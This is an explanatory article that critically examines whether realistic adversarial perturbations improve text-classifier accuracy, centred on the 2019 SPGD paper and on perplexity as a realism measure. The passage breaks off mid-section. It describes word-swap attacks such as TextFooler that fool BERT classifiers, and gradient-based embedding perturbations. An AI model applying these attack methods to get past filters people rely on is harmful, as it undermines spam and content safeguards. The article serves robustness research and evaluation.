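# Does realistic adversarial text improve generalisation, and how is realism measured?

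## How a text classifier is trained on perturbed text

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one of a fixed set of labels, such as "spam" or "legitimate mail". Developers build one by fitting a statistical model to thousands of correctly labelled examples, then testing it on new ones. In adversarial training, they also train it on altered examples, chosen because the current model gets them wrong or nearly wrong. This is meant to protect against people who alter their text to get past a filter, but it sometimes also reduces the classifier's mistakes on ordinary text. According to a 2019 proposal, this benefit grows as the altered text comes closer to what people actually write. The question is whether that proposal is correct.

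In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) altered a line from a film review, "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." They replaced "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully". The line was still clearly negative, but the classifier under attack changed its label. Their program, TextFooler, deletes each word in turn and ranks the words by how much each deletion shifts the classifier's scores. It then works down the ranking, trying near-synonyms until the label changes. Against BERT, a pre-trained language model that they had adapted to classify reviews from the film site IMDB, TextFooler changed about 6% of the words and cut accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6%.

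Classifiers of this kind still break under word swaps. In *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026) reduced one classifier's accuracy from 76.8% to 5.8% in their most successful attack. These classifiers are also still in use. In *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, Valdes Gonzalez (2026) compared the BERT family with prompted GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (both since superseded) on four standard datasets. The BERT models were competitive and often better, at a tenth to a hundredth of the cost and delay.

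### The training objective

For an input $x$, a classifier outputs a probability $p(y \mid x;\theta)$ for every label $y$, where $\theta$ denotes the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The loss measures how badly the model did on one labelled example. It is usually $L(x,y;\theta) = -\log p(y \mid x;\theta)$, which is about 0.1 when the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 and about 2.3 when it gives 0.1. Training lowers the average loss in many small steps. Each step computes the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the parameters the opposite way. A neural network computes with numbers, so its first layer replaces every word with an embedding, a vector of typically a few hundred numbers.

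An adversarial example is a slightly altered copy of $x$ that the model gets wrong although the correct label is still $y$. The alteration is called the perturbation. Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, add that it must be large enough to affect the model but small enough not to change the true class. The second condition matters because adversarial training gives the altered copy the original's label without anyone checking that it still applies. Wang, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models*, cite a study of common text perturbations in which a significant portion of the altered texts no longer fit their original label or caused human raters to disagree.

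The objective adds a second term to the ordinary loss, averaged over the $N$ training examples:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big[\,L(x_n,y_n;\theta) \;+\; \lambda \max_{\|r\|\le\epsilon} L(x_n+r,\,y_n;\theta)\Big]$$

The maximum picks out the most damaging perturbation $r$ within a radius $\epsilon$ of the example, and $\lambda$ sets how much that worst case counts. For a neural network no formula gives the worst point exactly. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, got round this by treating the loss near $x$ as a straight slope:

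$$L(x+r) \approx L(x) + g\cdot r, \qquad g=\nabla_x L(x,y;\theta)$$

Among all perturbations of length $\epsilon$, the product $g\cdot r$ is largest when $r$ points along the gradient, which gives

$$r_{\text{adv}} = \epsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}$$

and raises the loss by roughly $\epsilon\|g\|_2$. If the limit applies to each coordinate separately, the answer becomes $\epsilon\,\text{sign}(g)$, the version that Goodfellow and colleagues used. A training step then goes like this: compute the loss and its gradient with respect to the input, shift the input by $r_{\text{adv}}$, compute the loss again at the shifted point with the old label, and update $\theta$ to lower the weighted sum. The next step starts from the updated model, so the perturbations change as the model does.

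Goodfellow and colleagues worked with images of handwritten digits and weighted the two losses equally. Error on unaltered digits fell from 0.94% to 0.84%. A larger network of the same kind misclassified 17.9% of adversarial digits after this training, compared with 89.4% without it. They also remarked that their altered inputs are "unlikely to occur naturally", unlike the shifted copies that people usually add to image datasets. On their account, an adversarial example is useful because it exposes a flaw in the model, and its resemblance to real data matters little, which fits poorly with the idea that realism is what helps.

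Random noise is a much weaker treatment because a random vector in a space of $n$ dimensions is nearly at right angles to any fixed direction. Its dot product with the gradient is typically about $\epsilon\|g\|_2/\sqrt{n}$ in size, and is negative as often as positive. A film review of 239 words, with 256 numbers per word, has about 61,000 dimensions. To a first approximation, a random perturbation of that review therefore changes the loss by about 1/250 as much as a worst-case perturbation of the same length.

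A variant, virtual adversarial training, looks for the small shift that most changes the model's output probabilities and penalises that change. Neither step uses the label, so the method can also train on unlabelled text.

### Why text is harder than images

A small perturbation $r_{\text{adv}}$ can be added directly to an image's pixel values, but not to a word such as "contrived", because words are discrete. Changes to pixels can also be too small to see, while a changed word is visible and may alter the sentence's meaning. Researchers either search for changes to the actual words and characters or perturb the word embeddings.

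The search yields actual text, but the number of possible versions grows exponentially with sentence length. A sentence of $m$ words with $n$ candidate replacements for each has $(n+1)^m$ versions, which is nearly $7\times10^{20}$ for twenty words with ten synonyms each. Shortcuts like TextFooler's ranking make the search feasible, but it is still slow. In *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models* (Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues, 2022), fine-tuning BERT on IMDB took 79 minutes with ordinary training and about 1,500 minutes or more with word swaps generated during training.

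One way to perturb text is to shift its word embeddings. Embeddings are continuous, so the gradient formula applies unchanged, but a shifted vector lands between words and matches no text anyone could type. Perturbing the embeddings took about 160 minutes in one experiment.

Cohen, Simai and Shaham (2026), in *Small Data, Big Noise*, plotted the embeddings of altered sentences and found that most word-level edits stay inside the small region that embedding perturbations cover, while many character-level edits land outside it. Deleting a letter can make the model split a familiar word into unfamiliar fragments, which changes the vectors sharply. Their method combines real edits with the gradient used in embedding perturbation. They list every single-character variant of a sentence and use the gradient to choose the one that should raise the loss most, so the training example is still real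 text. On a task about how pairs of words relate, tested with letters deleted, accuracy was 60.7% after ordinary training, 60.8% with embedding perturbations alone and 65.1% with the combined method.

### Three kinds of accuracy

"Generalisation" is a slippery word in this literature, because a classifier can do well or badly on new text in at least three senses. Clean accuracy is the share of correct labels on unaltered test text from the same source as the training text. Out-of-domain accuracy is the same share on unaltered text from somewhere else, such as Yelp reviews for a model that learned from film reviews. Robust accuracy is the share that survives a stated attack. With $D$ for the training source, $D'$ for another source, $f$ for the classifier and $\delta_x$ for the worst perturbation the attack allows on $x$, Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized but not Robust?*,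 define them in effect as

$$\text{clean}=\Pr_{D}[f(x)=y],\quad \text{out-of-domain}=\Pr_{D'}[f(x)=y],\quad \text{robust}=\Pr_{D}[f(x+\delta_x)=y]$$

A training method can raise one kind of accuracy and lower another. Gokhale and colleagues trained models for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, on only the 10% of the training data that was hardest for simple models. Average out-of-domain accuracy rose from 61.7% to 65.8%, but clean accuracy fell from 89.6% to 62.6%, and accuracy on altered inputs fell for every type of alteration they tried.

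Adversarial training produces milder versions of the same conflict. Altinisik and colleagues trained BERT on IMDB reviews in several ways and measured all three outcomes, with robustness expressed as the share of attacks that succeed:

| Training method | Clean accuracy (IMDB) | Out-of-domain accuracy (Yelp) | Attack success, mean of four attacks (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.49% | 91.24% | 63.8% |
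| Embedding perturbations | 93.80% | 92.11% | 66.2% |
| Word swaps proposed by a language model | 92.70% | 89.15% | 49.2% |

Training on embedding perturbations slightly improved accuracy on unperturbed text but made the model slightly easier to fool on average. Training on word swaps had the opposite effects. The 0.31-point gain in clean accuracy from embedding perturbations is small enough that a different random seed might erase it, though the Yelp figure also rose. Embedding perturbations made two of the four attacks less successful and the other two more successful, raising TextFooler's success rate from 80.6% to 94.7%.

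A robustness score means little unless the attack is named. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) tested spam filters for text messages. Training BERT on one kind of character edit protected it well against related edits, but much less consistently against attacks that work differently, such as changes to the text's encoding.

Training a classifier to resist word swaps can sharply reduce its accuracy on clean text. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) describes a network that resists many simultaneous swaps on IMDB, but whose clean accuracy is 81%, down from 89%. In *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (2021), however, training on synonym swaps chosen by gradient, a method known as A2T, raised clean accuracy in all but two comparisons and out-of-domain accuracy in six of eight. Altinisik and colleagues ran the same method on IMDB and saw both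 fall, so the type of perturbation alone evidently does not determine whether accuracy rises or falls.

### The first experiments on text

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) introduced this way of training text classifiers in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, and knew of no earlier work that had used it to improve a text model. Their classifier was an LSTM, a network that processes a text word by word. They first trained it as a language model on labelled and unlabelled text together, then trained it to classify while perturbing the embeddings with the one-step gradient formula. A network could make any perturbation of fixed size harmless by learning very large embeddings, so they rescaled the embeddings to a standard mean and variance.

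They tested on five datasets: long film reviews (IMDB), reviews of electronics (Elec), Reuters news (RCV1), one-line film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) and Wikipedia entries (DBpedia). These are the error rates on unaltered test text, for the one-directional network:

| Training method | IMDB | Elec | RCV1 | Rotten Tomatoes | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 7.39% | 6.24% | 7.40% | 17.9% | 0.90% |
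| Random noise, labelled text | 7.20% | – | – | – | 0.85% |
| Random noise, labelled and unlabelled text | 6.78% | – | – | – | – |
| Adversarial | 6.21% | 5.61% | 7.12% | 16.8% | 0.79% |
| Virtual adversarial | 5.91% | 5.54% | 7.05% | 19.1% | 0.76% |
| Both combined | 6.09% | 5.40% | 6.97% | 16.6% | – |

IMDB has 25,000 test reviews, so adversarial training classified roughly 295 more of them correctly than the baseline did, and virtual adversarial training about 370 more. The random-noise rows separate the effect of choosing the worst direction from the effect of perturbing the data at all. On labelled text, noise accounted for 0.19 of the 1.18 points that adversarial training gained. With the 50,000 unlabelled reviews included, noise accounted for 0.61 of the 1.48 points that virtual adversarial training gained, about two fifths. Most of the benefit on IMDB came from choosing the direction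 of the perturbation, but a fair part of the improvement behind the headline 5.91% error rate is due more to unlabelled text than to adversarial training.

Miyato and colleagues also examined the word embeddings. After ordinary training, "bad" was the third-nearest neighbour of "good", because both adjectives go with the same nouns and a language model learns similar embeddings for them. After adversarial training it was nineteenth, and after virtual adversarial training twenty-first. This fits how the method works. If a small shift could move "good" to "bad", the worst-case perturbation would make that shift, so training pushes the two words apart.

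Rotten Tomatoes is the exception, because virtual adversarial training on its own raised the classifier's error there from 17.9% to 19.1%. The gap amounts to only about 13 of the 1,066 test snippets, although the figures rest on five random splits. The dataset has under 10,000 labelled snippets of about 20 words each, to which Miyato and colleagues had added nearly eight million unlabelled Amazon reviews. They suspected that the penalty on the unlabelled text outweighed the labelled loss, so the network learned to make stable predictions at the expense of correct ones. Adversarial training on the labelled snippets alone lowered the error to 16.8%, which supports their explanation. Cohen and colleagues, using the labelled form of the method on newer models, found that its benefit grew as the training set shrank, so scarce data is not the problem in itself.

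All of these results measure clean accuracy. Miyato and colleagues ran no attacks and did not test a second domain. They presented the method purely as a regulariser, to keep a model from fitting the quirks of its training set, and not as a defence. Their perturbed vectors match no word, and an attacker who can only submit text presumably has no access to the embedding layer. Training on these vectors still removed between a sixth and a fifth of the errors on IMDB. Perturbations therefore don't have to be realistic to improve accuracy, and the case for realism has to be that realistic alterations help more than these did.

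## The 2019 claim and the experiment behind it

Barham and Feizi (2019), in *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text*, concluded from an experiment on film reviews that "more realistic adversarial examples regularize better". That claim is about accuracy on unperturbed text, but they had set out to make adversarial examples that developers could read. A developer who wants to know what confused the classifier cannot read the perturbed embeddings of Miyato and colleagues. An earlier paper had tried to make such perturbations readable, and Barham and Feizi built on its code.

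### Steering perturbations towards real words

That earlier paper came from Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text*. They kept Miyato's training procedure but restricted the directions in which a word could move. For a word with embedding $w$ and another vocabulary word with embedding $w_k$, the direction from one to the other is

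$$d_k = \frac{w_k - w}{\|w_k - w\|_2}$$

The perturbation of that word is a weighted sum of these directions, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights sets the weights:

$$r = \sum_k \alpha_k d_k, \qquad \alpha = \epsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}, \qquad g = \nabla_\alpha L$$

By the chain rule, the $k$-th entry of $g$ is the rate at which the loss rises as the word moves towards word $k$, so the words that would raise the loss fastest get the largest weights. Summing over the whole vocabulary for every word would be slow, so Sato and colleagues used only each word's ten or so nearest neighbours.

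Sato and colleagues read a perturbation by taking the neighbour with the largest weight. In one positive review, their method moved "better" towards "worse", which makes obvious sense as an attack. They decoded Miyato's perturbation of the same review by finding the word it pointed to most nearly, and found that it moved the end-of-review marker towards "Analyze". Their own perturbations are only roughly readable, though. Barham and Feizi pointed out that the weights can be negative, so a word can move away from a neighbour as well as towards it. A sum of many directions also need not point at any single word.

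Sato and colleagues expected the restriction to cost accuracy, since it leaves the perturbation less freedom to do harm. In most of their tests accuracy rose instead. These are error rates on unaltered test text, with Miyato's method (the unrestricted perturbations) in their own re-implementation:

| Training method | IMDB | Elec | RCV1 | Rotten Tomatoes | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.05% | 6.24% | 12.01% | 17.36% | 0.94% |
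| Unrestricted perturbations | 6.12% | 5.94% | 10.93% | 15.84% | 0.92% |
| Combinations of neighbour directions | 6.08% | 5.58% | 10.07% | 14.24% | 0.99% |

Sato and colleagues suggested that the directions towards actual words hold information that helps a model generalise, which is already close to the 2019 claim. Their table supports this less strongly than it appears to. The difference is 10 reviews out of 25,000 on IMDB and 17 snippets out of 1,066 on Rotten Tomatoes. On Elec, the advantage almost disappears when compared with the 5.61% error that Miyato and colleagues had reported. On RCV1, every error rate is far above the 7.12% that Miyato and colleagues had reported, which Sato and colleagues attribute to a lack of computing resources for pre-training. On DBpedia, the restricted method did slightly worse than ordinary training. In detecting grammatical errors, the two kinds of perturbation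 scored 42.28 and 42.26, against 39.21 for ordinary training.

The control experiments on IMDB come closer to isolating the effect of real-word directions. Random noise gave an error of 6.74%. Moving each word towards neighbours picked at random from its ten nearest gave 6.69%, or about a dozen fewer misclassified reviews. Choosing the single most damaging neighbour for each word gave 6.64%, while the full method gave 6.08%. Nearly all of the gain on labelled text therefore came from finding a damaging combination of directions. When unlabelled reviews were included, random neighbours gave 6.08% against 6.44% for random noise, a difference of 90 reviews, so real-word directions may help somewhat when unlabelled text is plentiful.

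### How SPGD works

Barham and Feizi wanted each altered word to move towards exactly one other word, and most words to stay where they were. Their method, sparse projected gradient descent or SPGD, has three steps:

1. Compute a raw perturbation $r_i$ for every word with Miyato's gradient formula.
2. Find the unit directions from each word to its $K$ nearest neighbours. Pick the direction $u_i^*$ that has the largest dot product with $r_i$, and project $r_i$ onto it: $\hat r_i = (r_i\cdot u_i^*)\,u_i^*$.
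3. Rank the $N$ words of the text by the length of their raw perturbations. Keep the projected perturbations of the top $\lfloor(1-\sigma)N\rfloor$ words and set the rest to zero, where $\sigma$ is the sparsity.

Suppose a text has two words, A and B, with two-dimensional embeddings. Their raw perturbations are $(4, 3)$ and $(1, 0.5)$. Both words have neighbours in the directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and the sparsity is 0.5.

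For word A, the dot products with the two directions are 4 and 3, so SPGD chooses $(1, 0)$ and the projection is $(4, 0)$. For word B, they are 1 and 0.5, so SPGD again chooses $(1, 0)$ and the projection is $(1, 0)$. The raw perturbations have lengths $\sqrt{16+9}=5$ and $\sqrt{1+0.25}\approx1.12$. Since $\lfloor(1-0.5)\times2\rfloor=1$, SPGD keeps only the word with the longer perturbation. Word A therefore moves by $(4, 0)$, four units straight towards one neighbour, and word B does not move.

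The same numbers show roughly how much the restrictions reduce the perturbations' effect on the loss. The raw perturbations point along the gradient, so to a first approximation any perturbation raises the loss in proportion to its dot product with $(4, 3, 1, 0.5)$. This product is 26.25 for the raw perturbations, 17 after projection, and 16 (61% of the original) after word B's perturbation is removed. Nearly all of the reduction comes from the projection. Word B had a small gradient, so leaving it unchanged makes little difference to the loss, whether or not doing so also makes the text more realistic.

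In the running text, Barham and Feizi state the sparsity rule the other way round, setting the $\lfloor(1-\sigma)N\rfloor$ *smallest* perturbations to zero. The two versions agree for two words at a sparsity of 0.5. At 0.75, the setting in their experiment, a 240-word review would have 60 altered words under the pseudocode and 180 under the running text. The pseudocode fits both the word "sparsity" and their description of the results, in which only a handful of words shift.

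The pseudocode also has two errors. It divides each word's gradient by that gradient's own length, which would make all the raw perturbations equally long, so they couldn't be ranked by length. It also omits the minus sign that makes a perturbation lower the probability of the correct label. A comment next to the line identifies it as Miyato's formula, which normalises over the whole text and has the right sign, so the experiment presumably used that formula.

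### The experiment

Barham and Feizi trained on 21,246 IMDB film reviews and used another 3,754 to choose settings. The classifier was a one-directional LSTM that represented each word as 256 numbers. They chose it to match the earlier papers, knowing that stronger models existed (the best accuracy on IMDB at the time was 95.4%). They also trained an LSTM language model on the labelled training reviews and 50,000 unlabelled ones, and used its weights as the starting weights for all but one of the classifiers.

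The language model had a second job, which was to measure realism. Perplexity is the exponential of a language model's average negative log-probability per word, so a lower value means more predictable text. Barham and Feizi computed it for a large random sample of test reviews before and after perturbation, and took the difference as a measure of how far the altered reviews had drifted from real ones. The table combines their perplexity and accuracy results:

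| Training method | Step size $\epsilon$ | Perplexity of the reviews | Perplexity gap | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no pre-training | – | – | – | 89.83% |
| Ordinary, pre-trained | – | 117.93 (unaltered) | 0 | 92.69% |
| Unrestricted perturbations (Miyato's method) | 5 | 122.53 | 4.60 | 93.58% |
| Combinations of neighbour directions (Sato's method) | 15 | 123.86 | 5.93 | 93.58% |
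| SPGD, sparsity 0.75 | 25 | 119.02 | 1.09 | 93.54% |

SPGD reduced the perplexity gap by about three quarters compared with Miyato's method, and by more than four fifths compared with Sato's. Accuracy was nearly the same for all three. Barham and Feizi reported both findings accurately, then wrote that the findings together "strongly suggest" that realistic examples have a regularising advantage.

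### Whether the results support the claim

The results do not support the claim that realism improves regularisation. If it did, SPGD should have been the most accurate of the three methods, but it was the least accurate, although only by 0.04 points, or 10 reviews out of 25,000. Sato's perturbations had a wider perplexity gap than Miyato's, yet the two methods were equally accurate. Across all three methods, the gap varied more than fivefold while accuracy barely changed.

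A difference of ten reviews is not evidence that realism does harm. The sampling error of an accuracy near 93.5% on 25,000 reviews is about 0.16 points, four times that difference. Results for Miyato's method also differed by 75 reviews between the two papers. Sato and colleagues got an error of 6.12%, while Barham and Feizi got 6.42%, although they adapted Sato's code and used the same step size.

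Barham and Feizi ran each model at least five times and kept the best result. This favours a method whose results vary widely, because its best run lies further above its average. They reported no averages or spreads, so readers cannot tell how much this mattered. They also tuned the step size, number of neighbours and sparsity for SPGD, but took the settings for the older methods from Sato and colleagues. If anything, this difference should have helped SPGD.

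The only other support is Barham and Feizi's remark that higher sparsity, around 0.75, gave better test accuracy. They gave no figures, though this could have been valuable evidence because it compares versions of a single method that presumably differ in realism. A table of perplexity gap and accuracy at several levels of sparsity would have tested the claim far more directly than a comparison of three different methods.

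The methods also differ in the size of their perturbations, but the step sizes of 5, 15 and 25 don't reliably show by how much, because each method defines step size differently. In Miyato's method, it is the length of the whole perturbation. In Sato's, it limits the weights on the directions. In SPGD, it is the length before projection and sparsification, both of which shorten the perturbation. In 256 dimensions, the best aligned of 15 directions unrelated to the gradient would typically have a cosine of about 0.11 with it, so projection alone would reduce a step of 25 to less than 3. Directions towards real words are probably better aligned than that, but Barham and Feizi did not report average final lengths. SPGD's reviews may have scored as more realistic partly because SPGD perturbed them less.

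All three methods moved words only a little. Barham and Feizi note that, at the best settings, the shifted vectors tended to stay closer to the original word than to any other, so replacing each vector with its nearest word would mostly recover the original review. The altered sentences they print show the word each vector moved towards, as if the vector had reached it. The experiment therefore compared small shifts in embedding space, and the classifier never trained on a rewritten review.

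A more charitable reading is that SPGD regularised better for the amount of text it altered. It moved roughly a quarter of the words, each towards a single neighbour, and still gained 0.85 points over the pre-trained baseline, compared with 0.89 for the other methods. This is useful for a developer who wants readable adversarial examples, since the gain is only 0.04 points smaller. It also matches the paper's more modest statement that SPGD has a similar regularising effect to earlier methods.

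Even on this reading, it is unclear whether realism explains the result. SPGD leaves out the words whose perturbations would have raised the loss least, so omitting them should do little harm. One could separate the two explanations by moving the same quarter of the words straight along the gradient, rather than towards a neighbour, and adjusting the step so that the loss rose by the same amount. If accuracy stayed the same, the choice of words would explain the result, rather than the real-word directions. Barham and Feizi did not run this comparison. Sato's control with a single neighbour per word kept only about two fifths of the full method's gain, which suggests that SPGD's success depended a good deal on its larger step, its sparsity or both.

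### Keeping the correct label

Perturbing towards real words can make the training label wrong. Moving "better" towards "worse" is readable and plausible, but it can turn a positive review into a negative one that training still treats as positive. Sato and colleagues acknowledged that this direction might change the class. In another of their examples, replacing "this" with "that" left a plainly hostile review hostile but made the classifier label it positive.

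Barham and Feizi wrote that SPGD preserves the label only indirectly, by limiting how many words can move. This protection is weak because the words SPGD still moves are those with the greatest influence on the classifier, and in a film review those are often the words that express the reviewer's opinion. They reported that clear reversals of the label were rare in SPGD's output, but they gave no count or ratings by independent readers.

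They proposed a more direct remedy for future work, a class-conditional language model. Such a model, $p_l(x \mid y)$, estimates how likely a text is among texts with label $y$, for instance among positive reviews. The perturbation would become

$$d = -\epsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|}, \qquad g = \nabla_x\big[\log p(y\mid x) - \log p_l(x\mid y)\big]$$

Because of the minus sign in front, the text moves in a direction that lowers the classifier's confidence in the correct label and raises the text's likelihood as an example of that class. Changing "better" to "worse" in a positive review would usually make it less typical of positive reviews, so the added term would oppose the change.

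Bayes' rule separates what the new term rewards:

$$\log p_l(x\mid y) = \log p_l(x) + \log p_l(y\mid x) - \log p(y)$$

The last part does not depend on the text. The other two are the text's general likelihood and the language model's estimate of how likely the label is to still apply, so the proposed method would favour both realism and label preservation. That is sensible for making good training examples, but if accuracy improved, we could not tell which of the two was responsible. Barham and Feizi did not test the proposal.

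### Later tests

No later study appears to have rerun SPGD, but several are relevant to the claim. *Attention Meets Perturbations* (Kitada and Iyatomi, 2020) compared Miyato's and Sato's methods on ten datasets covering sentiment, news topics, question answering and inference. Sato's method scored higher on five and lower on five. On IMDB the scores were 89.65 and 89.64. The largest difference was on a set of 1,000 questions, where ordinary training reached 45.1%, Miyato's method 79.5% and Sato's 79.8%. Both methods improved on ordinary training by more than 34 points, but Sato's, which directs the perturbations at real words, gave only three more correct answers than Miyato's.

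Kitada and Iyatomi also tried adding random noise to the network's attention scores, which determine how much each word counts in the final decision. This matched or beat both embedding methods on all ten datasets. The noise doesn't correspond to any change in wording, so it is another unrealistic perturbation that works.

A closer test of the claim comes from Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, who cite Barham and Feizi's method but did not run it. They let each word's vector become a weighted average of the embeddings of its permitted substitutes. The weights are positive and add up to one, so the vector stays inside the region that the substitutes enclose. A penalty on the entropy of the weights then favours averages in which one word dominates. Increasing the penalty brings the perturbed vector closer to an actual word while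 the rest of the method stays the same. Dong and colleagues measured clean accuracy at four strengths of the penalty:

| Strength of the penalty | IMDB | SNLI (natural language inference) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.6% | 76.7% |
| 5 | 81.9% | 77.4% |
| 10 | 82.2% | 77.8% |
| 15 | 81.2% | 76.7% |

Accuracy rose as the vectors came closer to real words, then fell. On SNLI the rise of 1.1 points amounts to about 108 of 9,824 test examples, far more than the 10 reviews in the 2019 experiment. Dong and colleagues attribute the fall to too strong a penalty, which keeps the search from finding damaging perturbations. If so, realism helps only while the perturbations remain hard for the model. All of these accuracies are below those of ordinary training, which reached 87.2% on IMDB and 80.1% on SNLI with the same kinds of network, so more realistic perturbations only reduced the accuracy lost to this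 defence.

The most favourable evidence comes from Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Fluent Adversarial Examples for Natural Languages*. Their attack proposes changes of words one at a time, and is likelier to accept a change if a language model finds the new sentence probable and the classifier leans towards a wrong label. On SNLI its sentences had an average perplexity of 332, compared with 834 for an older attack based on a genetic algorithm. They added 250 adversarial examples to training sets of different sizes and measured clean accuracy:

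| Training examples | Ordinary training | With the genetic attack | With the lower-perplexity attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 58.9% | 58.8% | 60.0% |
| 30,000 | 65.8% | 66.1% | 66.9% |
| 100,000 | 73.0% | 73.6% | 73.5% |

The lower-perplexity examples helped more when training data were scarce, and the advantage disappeared at 100,000 examples. The attacks also differed in how they chose words, since only the newer one used the classifier's gradient. Three volunteers ranked 20 sets of sentences for fluency and placed the newer attack's sentences slightly behind the genetic attack's, so the gain in accuracy accompanied lower perplexity but not greater fluency.

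Some of the sentences also had the wrong label. In one example, the premise is that a man is holding a microphone in front of his mouth. The attack changed "a male has a device near his mouth" to "a man has a device near his home", which no longer follows from the premise. The classifier correctly changed its answer. Accuracy rose even though adversarial training with the original label would treat such answers as mistakes.

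*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) reports a similar comparison of TextFooler and a version with stricter quality requirements. From 9,595 film-review snippets, TextFooler produced 7,382 adversarial examples and the stricter version 825. Averaged over five random seeds, BERT's clean accuracy fell slightly with the TextFooler examples and rose slightly with the stricter ones. The direction of these changes fits the claim, but the TextFooler set was about nine times larger, so the difference may be due to the number of examples rather than their quality.

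Altinisik and colleagues found the opposite ordering when they compared actual word swaps with embedding perturbations. On short film-review snippets, BERT's clean accuracy was 85.27% after ordinary training and between 83.58% and 84.61% after training on three kinds of word swap. Training on embedding perturbations raised it to 86.59%. They suspect the swaps sometimes changed a review's meaning, so the model trained on some wrong labels.

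## Perplexity as a measure of realism

Barham and Feizi needed a way to say that one altered review was more realistic than another, and they chose perplexity. A language model reads a text in order and gives each word a probability, given the words before it. For a text of $N$ words, $w_1$ to $w_N$, perplexity is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\Big) = \Big(\prod_{i=1}^{N} p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\Big)^{-1/N}$$

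Suppose a model gives the four words of a short text the probabilities 0.2, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.25. Their product is 0.0025, so the text's perplexity is the fourth root of 1/0.0025, or 4.47. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) explains a perplexity of $k$ as the uncertainty of a choice between $k$ equally likely options, so the model's uncertainty here is about that of a choice between four or five words. Replacing the second word with a more unusual one that has a probability of 0.001 raises the perplexity to 14.1 if the other probabilities stay the same.

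The same hundredfold fall barely changes the perplexity of a long text, because perplexity averages over all the words. It raises perplexity by about 1.9% in a 240-word review (a factor of $100^{1/240}$), but by 29% in an 18-word snippet. A small gap on long reviews can therefore hide a conspicuous change, and gaps are not comparable between datasets whose texts differ in length.

### What the 2019 gaps amount to

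Raising the ratio of two perplexities to the power $N$ undoes the averaging and gives the change in the probability of the whole text. For a 240-word review, close to the average length on IMDB, the 2019 figures convert as follows, from a base of 117.93:

| Training method | Perplexity gap | Rise in perplexity | Times less likely the whole review becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted perturbations (Miyato's method) | 4.60 | 3.9% | about 10,000 |
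| Combinations of neighbour directions (Sato's method) | 5.93 | 5.0% | about 130,000 |
| SPGD | 1.09 | 0.9% | about 9 |

Two words in a review each becoming a hundred times less likely would account for Miyato's gap, and one word becoming nine times less likely would account for SPGD's. By this measure, all three methods therefore left the reviews close to the originals, and they differ from each other by the equivalent of a couple of surprising words per review.

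SPGD moved only about 60 of the 240 words, so its ninefold fall in probability works out to 3.6% per moved word. Miyato's method moves every word, and its ten-thousandfold fall works out to 3.8% per word. The comparison is rough, since Miyato's method moves most words very little and a few words a lot, and moving one word also affects how well the model predicts the next. But it suggests that SPGD narrowed the gap mainly by leaving three quarters of the words unchanged. There is little sign that moving a word towards a real neighbour made that word more plausible.

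Barham and Feizi cannot have used the perplexity formula they print. It averages the log-probabilities of whole reviews without dividing by the number of words, which would give a perplexity of around $10^{497}$ for reviews of this length. The values they report do fit their description of them as average per-word perplexities, so the printed formula is probably a mistake.

### Scoring a vector that matches no word

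A more serious problem is that a perturbed embedding lies between words, and a language model assigns probabilities only to words. Barham and Feizi do not explain how they used a language model to score perturbed embeddings. The gap would mean something different under each of the three obvious methods.

They may have fed the shifted vectors straight into the language model. It would accept them as input but still output probabilities for the words in its vocabulary, so it would presumably have been predicting the words of the original review. The gap would then measure how sensitive the language model's predictions are to the shifted vectors, without involving any altered text.

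They may instead have replaced each vector with the nearest word. This was usually the original word, so the gap would mostly reflect how often a vector had moved closer to a different word.

Or they may have used the word that each vector moved towards, as they did in their printed examples. The perplexity gaps seem too small for that. Miyato's method moves every word, so nearly the whole review would have changed, and real substitutions raise perplexity sharply. In *Towards Trustworthy NLP*, Ge, Hu and Zhao (2023) ran five attacks that change words or characters in IMDB reviews. Mean perplexity rose by between 35% and 154%, compared with 3.9% for Miyato's method in 2019. Ge and colleagues used a different scoring model, but that seems unlikely to explain so large a difference.

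Small perturbations would score well under either of the first two procedures, whatever their direction. This strengthens the suspicion that SPGD's gap is narrow partly because it moved the words so little.

### Length, repetition and punctuation

Perplexity also has faults when the text consists of ordinary words. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, used GPT-2 Large, a 2019 OpenAI model, to score 2,786 passages from Wikipedia articles that editors had rated good or better. Since all the passages were well written, a measure of quality should have given them similar scores.

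Short passages had much higher perplexities than long ones. Those under 25 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) mostly scored between 100 and 1,000, and scores became fairly stable only above 100 tokens. One sentence about the emperor Nero scored 77.3 and the sentence after it 187.9, yet the two together scored 60.6. The first words of any text are hard to predict because the model has no earlier context, and they have less effect on the average in a longer text. The figures from Ge and colleagues show the same pattern in reviews written by people. Their unaltered film-review snippets, about 18 words long, had mean perplexities above 300, while their unaltered IMDB reviews, about 162 words long, had means below 94.

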